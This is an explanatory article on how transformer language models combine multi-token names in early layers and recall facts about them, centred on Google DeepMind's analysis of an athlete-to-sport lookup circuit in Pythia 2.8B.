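# How early transformer layers combine name tokens and look up facts

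## Why a name made of several tokens needs a lookup

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on large amounts of text also enables it to state facts. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model with a few billion parameters continues with "basketball". The answer isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call this factual recall and study it as part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs through the computations inside it.

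Models read text in tokens, which are often words or fragments of words, and many names of people, places and things span two or more. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to determine which sport Michael Jordan played, because many people share each name. Before it can answer, the model has to combine the tokens into a representation of one particular person, from which later parts of the network can read facts about him. Experiments since 2022 place most of this work in the early layers, but how those layers do it is much less clear.

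### From tokens to "basketball"

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, have a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The two models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words get one token each, and rarer words are split into several. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that "Harvard" is one token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". "Michael Jordan" is an easy case, with one token for each name.

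The model starts from a stored vector for each token, its embedding, and from there on keeps a running vector at every position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron).

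Attention heads copy information only from earlier positions to later ones, so nothing about "Jordan" reaches the "Michael" position. The model can first combine the two halves of the name at "Jordan", which is why experiments on names mostly look at the last token.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. Leaving out some constants and a rescaling step, it computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

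The first matrix maps the incoming vector $x$ to a much wider one, and the function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. Each resulting entry is a neuron. The second matrix gives every neuron a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The simplest choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Many language models use a smoothed version called the GELU. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and the MLP layer would be linear.

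Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised account of how these parts handle the example. An attention head carries information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" position. An MLP layer there detects that the two occur together, and its output weights add properties associated with the pair, such as "plays basketball" or "Chicago Bulls player". Another head later carries these properties to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Beckmann assigns each property its own neuron to make the account easier to follow, but real models mostly do not work this way.

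A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "first name is Michael" or "plays basketball". The term has no settled definition, and Gurnee and colleagues use it for any property of the input that most people would recognise. Models usually represent features as directions in the space of activations. If "plays basketball" has a direction, the vector at "Jordan" should have an unusually large component in that direction.

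Models appear to represent far more features than they have neurons or dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up some of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into a correct zero. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

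### Why adding the tokens is not enough

When an attention head copies "Michael" to the "Jordan" position, the residual stream there holds something like a sum of two vectors. In a December 2023 series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team showed that this is almost literally true for two-token names in the openly released model Pythia 2.8B. Adding one vector for the first name to one for the surname gives the following MLP layers enough to recover most athletes' sports.

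Suppose now that a later component reads "plays basketball" from this sum with a linear function $f$, and counts a name as a basketball player's whenever $f$ exceeds some threshold $t$. Tim Duncan also played basketball. But a linear function of a sum is the sum of its values on the parts, so

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

since both sides add up the same four numbers. If the two real players each score above $t$, the left side exceeds $2t$. Then so does the right side, and at least one of the swapped names must score above $t$ as well.

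For example, suppose $f$ gives "Michael" 3, "Tim" 1, "Jordan" 4 and "Duncan" 2. In the second column of scores below, $f$ gives "Duncan" 5 instead.

| Name | Score with "Duncan" at 2 | Score with "Duncan" at 5 | Score with two AND neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With "Duncan" at 2, the threshold has to sit below 3 to let Tim Duncan in, and both swapped names come in with him. With "Duncan" at 5, a threshold of 5.5 keeps Tim Jordan out, but Michael Duncan now scores higher than either real player. No other choice of numbers escapes this. Longer vectors do not help, and neither does a constant term, which adds the same amount to both sides. (Readers who have met the exclusive-or problem in a textbook on neural networks will recognise it.)

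What the model needs is a Boolean AND: a step that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together and to neither alone. One neuron can do it. Let is_michael and is_jordan be 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and take

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1)$$

This gives 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three names. A second neuron does the same for "Tim" and "Duncan". If both neurons write to the "plays basketball" direction, the last column gives the resulting scores, and any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the names correctly.

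A model needs at least two neurons to recognize both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan from their summed tokens without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Google DeepMind explains that a single "basketball neuron" with the summed tokens of every player as its input pattern must misfire. Its input is a linear function of the sum, and a ReLU only cuts off low values, so a neuron active on both players is also active on at least one of the swapped names. A model can avoid this by using separate detectors for separate names, or by having an earlier layer replace the sum with a vector specific to the full name, which Google DeepMind calls hashing.

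Moving every term of the same equation to one side gives a test for whether a neuron computes an AND. The neuron's score is its average activation on Michael Jordan, minus its average on other people called Jordan, minus its average on other people called Michael, plus its average on people with neither name. A neuron that is linear in the two tokens scores 0. An AND scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

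Giving each person a dedicated detector neuron would be simple to interpret, but it seems to require more neurons than a model has. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, has about 5 million neurons, and think it can probably recognise more people than that. They also doubt that linear combinations of token embeddings could hold what a model has learned about these people. If both points are right, the detectors have to share neurons, which is again superposition, now in the computation as well as in the storage of its results. There is less theory about superposition in computation. When features are stored, the only drawback is that their directions overlap, but computing new features passes those overlaps through a non-linear function.

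The argument also applies to linear probes, which are linear classifiers that researchers fit to a model's activations to test whether some property is readable there. A probe for sport on summed name tokens can beat chance, since some names lean towards a sport, but it cannot get every foursome of the kind described above right. If a probe at a later layer succeeds on names that were not used to fit it, some non-linear step in between has probably made the sport linearly readable. That success does not show that the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features, and reserve the upper end for work that changes a feature and measures the effect on the output.

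### Enrichment, then extraction

Researchers get that stronger evidence from two kinds of intervention. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and see what the model gets worse at. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another to see what information it carries over.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used an early form of patching that they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving that answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its clean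 value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers mattered much more than attention at that token, where the best MLP restoration recovered 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive an encoding of the subject and output memorised properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

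Geva and colleagues followed the information in finer steps, in GPT-2 at the same size and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 queries per model, all answered correctly. To see what a vector held, they projected it onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football quarterback, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". They then measured the attributes rate, the share of the 50 tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. By comparison, the average of a name's token embeddings in GPT-2 scored only about 4%, and the best single token about 19%.

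Ablation suggests that the increase comes mainly from early MLP updates. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP updates at that position over ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the attributes rate fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. They call this stage enrichment, and it happens before the model selects any one attribute.

Selection happens later, mostly in attention heads. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, the attention update at the last position had the final answer as its top token in at least one layer. The heads do more than copy, because the answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was around 1,000. Extraction also depends on an enriched subject. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads the subject's vectors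 from early layers, the extraction rate dropped by up to half.

Meng and colleagues refer to middle layers and Geva and colleagues to early ones, but part of this difference is terminology, because the strongest state in the tracing experiment, at layer 15 of 48, is in the first third of the network. They seem to disagree more substantially about storage. Geva and colleagues found that for 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2, some attention head had the link from subject to answer in its own parameters, so the MLP layers do not store all of these links. Their vocabulary projection is also only approximate, especially in early layers, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

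The same outline holds in newer models. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched activations between prompts such as "capital of France" and "capital of Japan" in four models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 families. In early and middle layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" switched the answer to "Tokyo" 90–100% of the time, while replacing the vector at the last position did so in about 2% of cases. In late layers the pattern reversed. The test items were countries, verbs, nouns and the like, so the results show where the information is at each depth, but not how a model combines the tokens of a longer name.

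### Compound words, and the missing mechanism

Combining the tokens of a word or name into a representation of the whole is called detokenization. Gurnee and colleagues looked for it in seven models from the openly released Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts. For each compound, they searched for neurons that were active on the full phrase but inactive when either word was paired with a different one, which is the AND condition described above.

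Gurnee and colleagues found many such neurons, and some separated the cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". No single neuron identifies "social security". But when the researchers added up the activations of three of these neurons from one layer, the total was clearly higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else in the text, because few other phrases activate all three.

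Phrases suit this arrangement because only one of them can end at any given token. "Social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same position, so they avoid the problem in the three-direction example, where two features were present at once. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights paired with strongly negative constants in the early layers, as their idealised model of phrase detection in superposition predicts. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) also finds detokenization concentrated early, in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models.

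None of this explains the mechanism for names. Geva and colleagues switched off the updates from ten layers at a time, which identifies the layers but not the neurons in them. Gurnee and colleagues did study neurons, but for a short list of set phrases and mostly by observing when the neurons were active. When they ablated individual neurons that tracked facts about people, such as occupation, the model's answers barely changed. They suggest that the fact was already present by then or that other neurons also carried it.

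Joining a name and looking up its facts may not be separate steps. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a detector for "Eiffel Tower" could do both at once by writing "is in Paris" directly to the residual stream. In that case, a single layer of shared AND neurons might produce "basketball" from "Michael" and "Jordan". If the early MLP layers instead build on one another's output, they must produce intermediate results, and it is an open question whether a person could make sense of them.

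## How the athlete lookup in Pythia 2.8B was isolated

It is hard to tell from a whole language model whether the early MLP layers look up a fact in one step or several, because every layer does many things at once. In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team picked one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and removed as much of the rest of the model as it could. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) introduced the project as an attempt to understand computation in superposition, and noted that none of the earlier studies they drew on had focused on the early MLP layers at the level of neurons. The terms "multi-token embedding" and "hash and lookup" come from their series of five posts.

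Athletes suited the purpose because each sport has many of them. The team used Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the task competently for many athletes.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for its answers on some task. The athlete circuit has three parts. Attention layers 0 and 1 (of Pythia 2.8B's 32 layers, numbered from 0) combine the name's tokens at the position of the last one. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a vector that holds the sport in linearly readable form. Much later in the model, a few attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The most important is head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20).

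### Choosing the athletes

The team used one-shot prompts, which give the model one worked example before the question. The example was always "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and the next line was the question, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team chose golf to avoid favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports under test. Without an example the model did much worse, and often gave substantial probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. Google DeepMind guesses that the example raises the scores of all sports and leaves the lookup more or less unchanged.

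The names came from Wikidata, a public database. The team started with several thousand athletes and kept the roughly 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability over its whole vocabulary. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which reused the dataset to test methods for editing and removing facts, gives the number as 1,567. Because the team kept only these athletes, the full model is right about everyone in the dataset. The accuracies that follow measure how often it is still right after parts of it are removed.

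Keeping only correct answers can include lucky guesses. If the model had no information about 1,000 of the athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, it would be right about 333 times, and a filter on correctness alone would keep those 333 as known facts. Google DeepMind set the 50% threshold to reduce this effect. When the model has no information about an athlete, it should spread its probability over the three sports, so none of them gets much more than a third and the athlete is excluded.

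The threshold does not filter out confident guesses that happen to be correct. A name's cultural origin, or a surname shared with one famous player, might raise the probability of baseball to 70% even when the model has stored no facts about the person. If that person plays baseball, he stays in the dataset.

Evidence from other models suggests that this matters. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL that Meng and colleagues had used for causal tracing. They judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts, such as a word shared by the subject and the answer, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

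Saynova and colleagues then built cleaner test sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For exact recall, they kept correct answers that were stable across paraphrases, had no such shortcut and concerned well-known subjects. For shortcuts, they used invented people, about whom there is nothing to memorise. In GPT-2 XL, exact recall produced a clear causal-tracing peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, while the shortcut cases had no decisive position. When they mixed exact recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal parts, the average still looked much like exact recall, although two thirds of the cases were shortcuts or guesses.

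The athlete study has a version of the same problem. A simplified circuit can reproduce a confident guess as easily as a memorised fact, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Guesses are probably a minority, though. Nanda and colleagues argue that a model could not come close to decent accuracy from patterns in names without memorisation. Google DeepMind also found that a linear probe on the summed tokens of two-token names reached only about 50% accuracy on names it had not seen, where chance is about 33%. This does not rule out shortcuts that depend on both tokens together. A measure of how well known each athlete is, like the Wikipedia page views that Saynova and colleagues used, would help to separate guesses from memorised facts.

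The filter also removes athletes whose sport the model knows only weakly, so the results describe its better-learned facts.

### Gathering the name at its last token

The first part of the circuit is simpler in Pythia than in many other transformers. In Pythia, a layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, whereas usually the MLP reads the residual stream after the heads have updated it. The input to MLP layer 0 is therefore just the embedding of the token at its own position. Since its output depends only on that token, one could replace this MLP with a second embedding table, with one row per token in the vocabulary, without changing the model's output.

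Each token thus has two embeddings, one from the ordinary table and one from MLP 0. The heads in layers 0 and 1 move these to the last token of the name. When the team ablated either of these attention layers, sport recall collapsed. MLP 1 mattered far less. Google DeepMind thinks MLP 1 helps later heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete, which affects whether they attend to the name but has little to do with which sport they extract from it.

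For names of exactly two tokens, the team could reduce all this to an addition. How strongly a head attends from the surname to the first name normally varies from one athlete to the next. The team fixed these attention weights at their averages. A head with fixed weights only applies a fixed matrix to what it reads, so the vector that enters layer 2 at the surname becomes

$$x = e_{\text{first}}(s) + e_{\text{last}}(t) + b$$

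where $s$ is the first-name token, $t$ the surname token, and $b$ a constant that comes from the marker at the start of the text. Writing $E$ for the ordinary embedding and $M$ for the output of MLP 0, the two terms are

$$e_{\text{last}}(t) = E(t) + M(t)$$

$$e_{\text{first}}(s) = A_0\,E(s) + A_1\,\big(E(s) + M(s)\big)$$

The matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$ summarize what the heads in layers 0 and 1 do to a vector when they move it from the first name to the surname. $A_0$ acts only on the ordinary embedding, because the heads in layer 0 read the residual stream before MLP 0 adds its output.

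For "Tim Duncan", the model in effect takes the row for "Tim" from one table and the row for "Duncan" from another, and adds them. The two tables write to different subspaces, so the sum for a person with the first name Duncan differs from the sum for a person with that surname. The limits on linear readouts described earlier still apply, because the result is a sum. In this simplified model, any step that depends on the pairing of first name and surname has to happen in the MLP layers that follow.

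Google DeepMind suspects that a similar sum, with a different table for each position, would describe longer names too, but did not pursue it.

### The lookup in MLP layers 2 to 6

The team had two reasons to doubt that the lookup could be studied on its own. One was the prompt. It mentions a sport twice before the model reaches the athlete's name, once in the word itself and once as golf, and this might be what causes the model to retrieve a sport. So the team also ran the model on bare names, such as "George Brett", with only a start-of-text marker in front. The sport was almost as easy to read from the early layers as before. The model apparently looks it up whenever it meets the name, whether or not anything in the text calls for it. (In ordinary text, Nanda and colleagues found that even the first layers depend slightly on more distant words.)

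The team calls the result a multi-token embedding because the vector for a full name seems to be roughly the same wherever the name occurs. A single token's ordinary embedding is also the same in every context.

The other doubt was that gathering the tokens and looking up the fact might overlap, with attention heads in layers 3 or 4 still moving parts of the name while the MLP layers have already begun the lookup. To test this, the team mean-ablated every attention layer from layer 2 onwards, replacing its output with the average over the dataset. This removes whatever differs between athletes and keeps what they have in common. Accuracy fell only slightly, which fits the attention patterns, since most heads in these layers do not attend specifically to the earlier name tokens.

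Leaving out the constant averages, the lookup is then a plain stack of MLP layers at a single position:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + \text{MLP}_k(x_{k-1}), \qquad k = 2, \dots, 6$$

The lookup starts from the combined name tokens and ends with a vector from which a linear function can read the sport. No information from other positions enters in between. The lookup can't be fully separated from the combining step, because the embeddings of some surnames already carry some information about the sport. The team claims only that most of the accuracy beyond what these embeddings provide arises after the tokens are combined.

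Layer 6 is a somewhat arbitrary place to stop. Google DeepMind writes that it could have chosen almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15, because each added layer makes the simplified circuit match the full model better. The gains begin to diminish around layer 5.

### L16H20 and a probe that needs no training

The team worked backwards from the answer, starting with the final part of the circuit. It used path patching, a variant of activation patching. For example, the team ran the model on a prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan and on one about the baseball player George Brett. It then replaced one component's output at the end of the Duncan prompt with the same component's output from the Brett prompt, but only along the direct route to the model's final scores, leaving all other computations in the Duncan run unchanged. If this reduced basketball's lead over baseball, the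 component had been contributing directly to the correct answer.

Only a fairly small set of components had much effect. The six strongest attention heads mostly attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise they tend to attend to the start-of-text marker or a line break, as heads often do when there is no relevant information to move. Since these heads directly push the output towards the correct sport, the sport must already be represented at the name token they attend to. A few of the heads specialise, such as L19H24, which was consistently important only for baseball players.

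L16H20 plays the largest role, in two ways. At the end of the prompt, it reads the sport from the athlete's name and raises that sport's score. At the last name token, it usually attends to that same token and writes the sport back into the residual stream. The other five heads, all in later layers, get much of their information from this output. L16H20's input at the name comes mostly from the MLP layers below it.

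An attention head does two separable things. It computes how much weight to give each position, and it applies a fixed linear map to the vectors it finds there. Suppose L16H20 attends entirely to the last name token. Then its effect on the answer is linear. The vector $x$ passes through the head's value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$, and the model's final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into a score for each token. Each sport in the dataset is a single token and has one vector $u_s$ in the unembedding. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for sport $s$ is

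$$\text{score}_s(x) = u_s^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, (x - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of $x$ over the dataset. The sport with the highest score is the prediction.

The L16H20 probe is a linear probe with three outputs, and all its weights come from the model. The team took only the average from the data, and computing it needs no labels. A trained probe can pick up accidental patterns in its labelled examples, and those examples can't then be used for a fair test. The team still used trained probes for much of the project because they are quicker to set up, and they also gave good accuracy by layer 6. Unlike those, the L16H20 probe follows a route that the model itself uses to produce its answer.

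Google DeepMind also mentions the shortcut of building such a probe from every head in the model and picking the most accurate one. With so many heads, one may do well by chance, so the team recommends first narrowing the candidates by their effect on the output.

### What each simplification cost

Replacing the model's computation from layer 16 onwards with the probe lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Part of that loss may occur because the probe always reads the last token of the name, while for some athletes L16H20 attends to an earlier one. The team conjectures that some long names become unambiguous before they end, for instance after four tokens out of five, and that the model looks up the sport there.

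The team also applied the same probe at earlier layers, subtracting each layer's own average. This is equivalent to mean-ablating all the layers between the probed layer and layer 16. In the table of results, "name only" means the model was given only the start-of-text marker and the name, with attention averaged out from layer 2 onwards.

| What remains of the model | Athletes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
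| Full model | All | 100% (by selection) |
| Full prompt, L16H20 probe at layer 16 | All | 98% |
| Full prompt, L16H20 probe at layer 6 | All | about 90% |
| Name only, MLP layers up to 15 | All | 94% |
| Name only, MLP layers up to 6 | All | 85% |
| As above, MLP 1 also averaged, up to 15 | All | 90% |
| As above, MLP 1 also averaged, up to 6 | All | 81% |
| Sum of two embeddings, then MLP layers 2 to 6 | Two-token names | 86% |

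With the full prompt, accuracy has largely levelled off by layer 8. Removing both the context and the later attention lowers accuracy by about five points at layer 6, and removing MLP 1 lowers it by four more. Holding the attention weights fixed, the last step before the two-token model, has little further effect.

The 86% in the last row and the 81% above it cover different athletes, so the higher figure is not an improvement. The steps up to and including the removal of MLP 1 used the whole dataset, including names of three or more tokens. The reduction to a sum of two embeddings, and the model that Google DeepMind built on it, are limited to two-token names, which include only about 100 different first names and 100 different surnames.

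Still, 86% is high for so little of the model. It takes two table entries and a constant as input, runs them through five MLP layers at one position, and outputs three numbers. The team did not train any of it for the task. A linear probe on the same input gets about 50%, so most of the conversion from names to sports happens in the five MLP layers.

The rise from 85% to 94% between layers 6 and 15 is harder to explain. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 feed strongly into L16H20, and Google DeepMind believes that the layers after 6 amplify a sport that the model has already found. But the team also notes that amplification improves a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. If the later layers only scaled up the three scores, the sport with the highest score at layer 6 would still have the highest score at layer 15. For about one athlete in eleven, these layers seem to do something more. They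 might look up further facts, or they might convert sport information that the probe misses at layer 6 into a form that the probe can read. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone, but they suggest that most of the lookup, though not all of it, happens in layers 2 to 6.

### One task, one model and 50,000 neurons

How well a circuit appears to match its model depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this mainly on a GPT-2 circuit that works out who receives something in sentences about two people. The researchers who found that circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections between components instead of replacing the components' whole output, the typical score rose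 well above 100%. Other reasonable choices lowered it. Miller and colleagues report similar sensitivity for other circuits, and the athlete circuit is one of their case studies.

They conclude that the ablation method partly determines what task a circuit performs. In the athlete study, mean ablation keeps everything the 1,500 prompts have in common, including whatever leads the model to answer with a sport. Patching between athletes from different sports does the same. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses among baseball, basketball and football, but not why it names a sport at all.

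Miller and colleagues released a software library, auto_circuit, with their paper, and it includes a version of the athlete circuit. According to the library's documentation page, *Sports players official*, the circuit's precise set of connections is "somewhat ambiguous" because the original study concentrated on probing. The library's version uses three-token names, which are more common in the dataset, so it leaves out the reduction to a sum of two embeddings.

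The amount of data is a more basic limit. Each of the five MLP layers has about 10,000 neurons, so the lookup involves about 50,000, and the team had 1,500 facts to work out what they do. Many different accounts of the neurons would fit so few facts equally well, which is why Nanda and colleagues call the problem "fairly under-determined". They expect that even Pythia 2.8B contains more than 50,000 facts in total, so the athletes' sports would be a small part of what these layers store. A neuron that looks irrelevant or erratic on athletes may have a clear role for cities or films.

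The detailed evidence also comes from one kind of fact in one model. Nanda and colleagues predict that the same outline holds wherever a model recognises an entity and recalls something about it, but they do not extend this to questions that chain several facts together. Their prediction fits the broader findings of Geva and colleagues. In a later review of the project, Nanda still considered its circuit analysis among the most trustworthy work on factual recall, while admitting to bias. But Nanda called the overall results "fairly negative" because of what the team found when it went on to examine the 50,000 neurons themselves.

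## Do single neurons recognise whole names? The Pythia tests

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with the simplest hypothesis they could think of that still involved a lot of superposition. In this hypothesis, which they call single-step detokenization, many neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 each recognise a full name directly from its tokens. Each neuron works independently and outputs every fact the model has stored about the person. The team deliberately made the hypothesis strong so that experiments could refute it, and didn't expect it to be exactly true. They say it came largely from Nanda's intuition and that many other hypotheses are possible.

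### Sharing neurons between names

The hypothesis builds on the AND neuron from earlier:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1)$$

Pythia's neurons use a GELU, but a ReLU approximates it well enough for this argument. Since the model probably can't spare a dedicated neuron for every athlete, the hypothesis has each neuron respond to many athletes and each athlete activate many neurons. For example, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan could share the neuron

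$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_tim} + \text{is\_jordan} + \text{is\_duncan} - 1)$$

which computes (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan).

| Name | is_michael | is_jordan | Dedicated neuron | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
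| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shared neuron is wrongly active on the swapped names, and on either real player it writes the facts about both. The model can tolerate these errors if every athlete activates a different set of neurons. Suppose Michael Jordan shares one neuron with Tim Duncan, another with the baseball player George Brett and a third with the football player Andy Dalton. "Michael Jordan" activates all three neurons, which together write his facts to the residual stream three times and each other player's facts once. "Tim Jordan" activates only the neuron for Jordan and Duncan, which writes each man's facts once. The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues added up to identify "social security" work in much the same way.

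A single MLP layer could in principle do all of this. If the neurons are spread over five layers, the layers just add up their contributions. That has consequences the team could check:

- No neuron needs another neuron's output, so blocking what one MLP layer passes to the next should do no harm.
- The AND depends only on the name, so the neurons that matter for Michael Jordan's sport should matter just as much for his college or his team.
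- The neurons that write to the readout, head L16H20, should form the AND in their own activation function, and not receive it ready-made from earlier neurons.

### Cutting the paths between layers

Gurnee and colleagues thought models almost certainly combine features across several layers, but left this for later work. Google DeepMind tested it for athletes by blocking the path between each pair of MLP layers from 2 to 6. To block the path from layer 2 to layer 4, for instance, the team gave layer 4 the average of layer 2's output over all athletes. The attention heads that extract the sport still received layer 2's real output, so any damage must come from what layer 4 could no longer get from layer 2.

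Blocking these paths made the model significantly worse, especially when the path started at layer 2. Replacing the average with layer 2's output for another athlete gave similar results. The layers therefore seem to build on one another's output.

The damage changed accuracy relatively little. It showed much more clearly in the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, and in a measure of how far the model's whole output distribution had moved. We would expect this when many components contribute to the same answer. If blocking a path lowers the probability of "basketball" from 90% to 60%, the answer is still correct, but the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51.

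Nanda used this result to answer a reader who suggested that layers 2 to 6 might all do roughly the same computation in parallel, with each one just making the model more confident. If the layers worked that way, the connections between them wouldn't matter this much.

The result does less damage to the hypothesis than it might seem, however. Google DeepMind considers composition between layers only weak evidence against it, whereas a lack of composition would have been strong evidence in its favour. The reason is that layer 2 could apply the same fixed transformation to every name. Suppose it always adds a second copy of the surname's embedding. An AND neuron in layer 3 would then receive the surname at double strength and would give it half the weight:

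$$\text{ReLU}\left(\text{is\_michael} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times \text{is\_jordan}) - 1\right)$$

The neuron's output on "Michael Jordan" is 1. If the team replaces layer 2's copy with an average over all surnames, hardly any of "Jordan" remains in it, and the neuron's output drops to about ½. Blocking the path causes this large drop even though layer 2 does not combine "Michael" and "Jordan", and the neuron in layer 3 recognises the name in one step.

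Amplification is another possibility. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two ways a component A can affect an output through a component B. In mediation, A's information reaches the output only through B. In amplification, A also affects the output directly, and B boosts what A wrote. Cutting the connection from A to B hurts performance in both cases, so layer 2 might already write "plays basketball" for some athletes, and later layers might only strengthen it.

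### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

To test whether the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, the Google DeepMind researchers needed several facts per athlete. These were hard to collect in bulk, so they chose just Michael Jordan and found nine facts about him that Pythia got right: his sport, league, team and shirt number, the state where he went to college, the year the NBA drafted him, the year he played at the Olympics, the film he starred in and the team he owned.

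The team then mean-ablated every neuron in layers 2 to 6 at the "Jordan" token, one at a time, and recorded how much each ablation changed the log probability of the correct answer for each fact. For answers longer than one token, it used only the first token. It correlated these effects across neurons for each of the 36 pairs of facts.

If a neuron detects "Michael Jordan" and writes out everything about him, removing it should make all nine answers less likely. The correlations should then be high, though perhaps not perfect, because each neuron also writes out facts about other people. They were very low. Only the draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992) were even moderately correlated. Google DeepMind suspects that this is because both answers are years, but has no good explanation of why that would matter. The team also checked scatter plots for structure not captured by a single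 correlation figure, and saw no relationship.

This result is consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which neurons recognise the full name but each write out only some of the facts. One neuron might contribute to a person's sport and another to their college. The result may also be specific to Pythia, since *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that affect many facts about one entity.

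Still, some of the low correlations are surprising even if the model stores facts separately. Anyone who plays in the NBA plays basketball, so one would expect some neurons to matter for both a player's league and his sport. Either the model stores even these facts separately, or single-neuron ablation is too noisy to detect the overlap. Comparing two phrasings of the same fact would help settle this by showing how high the correlations can get with this method.

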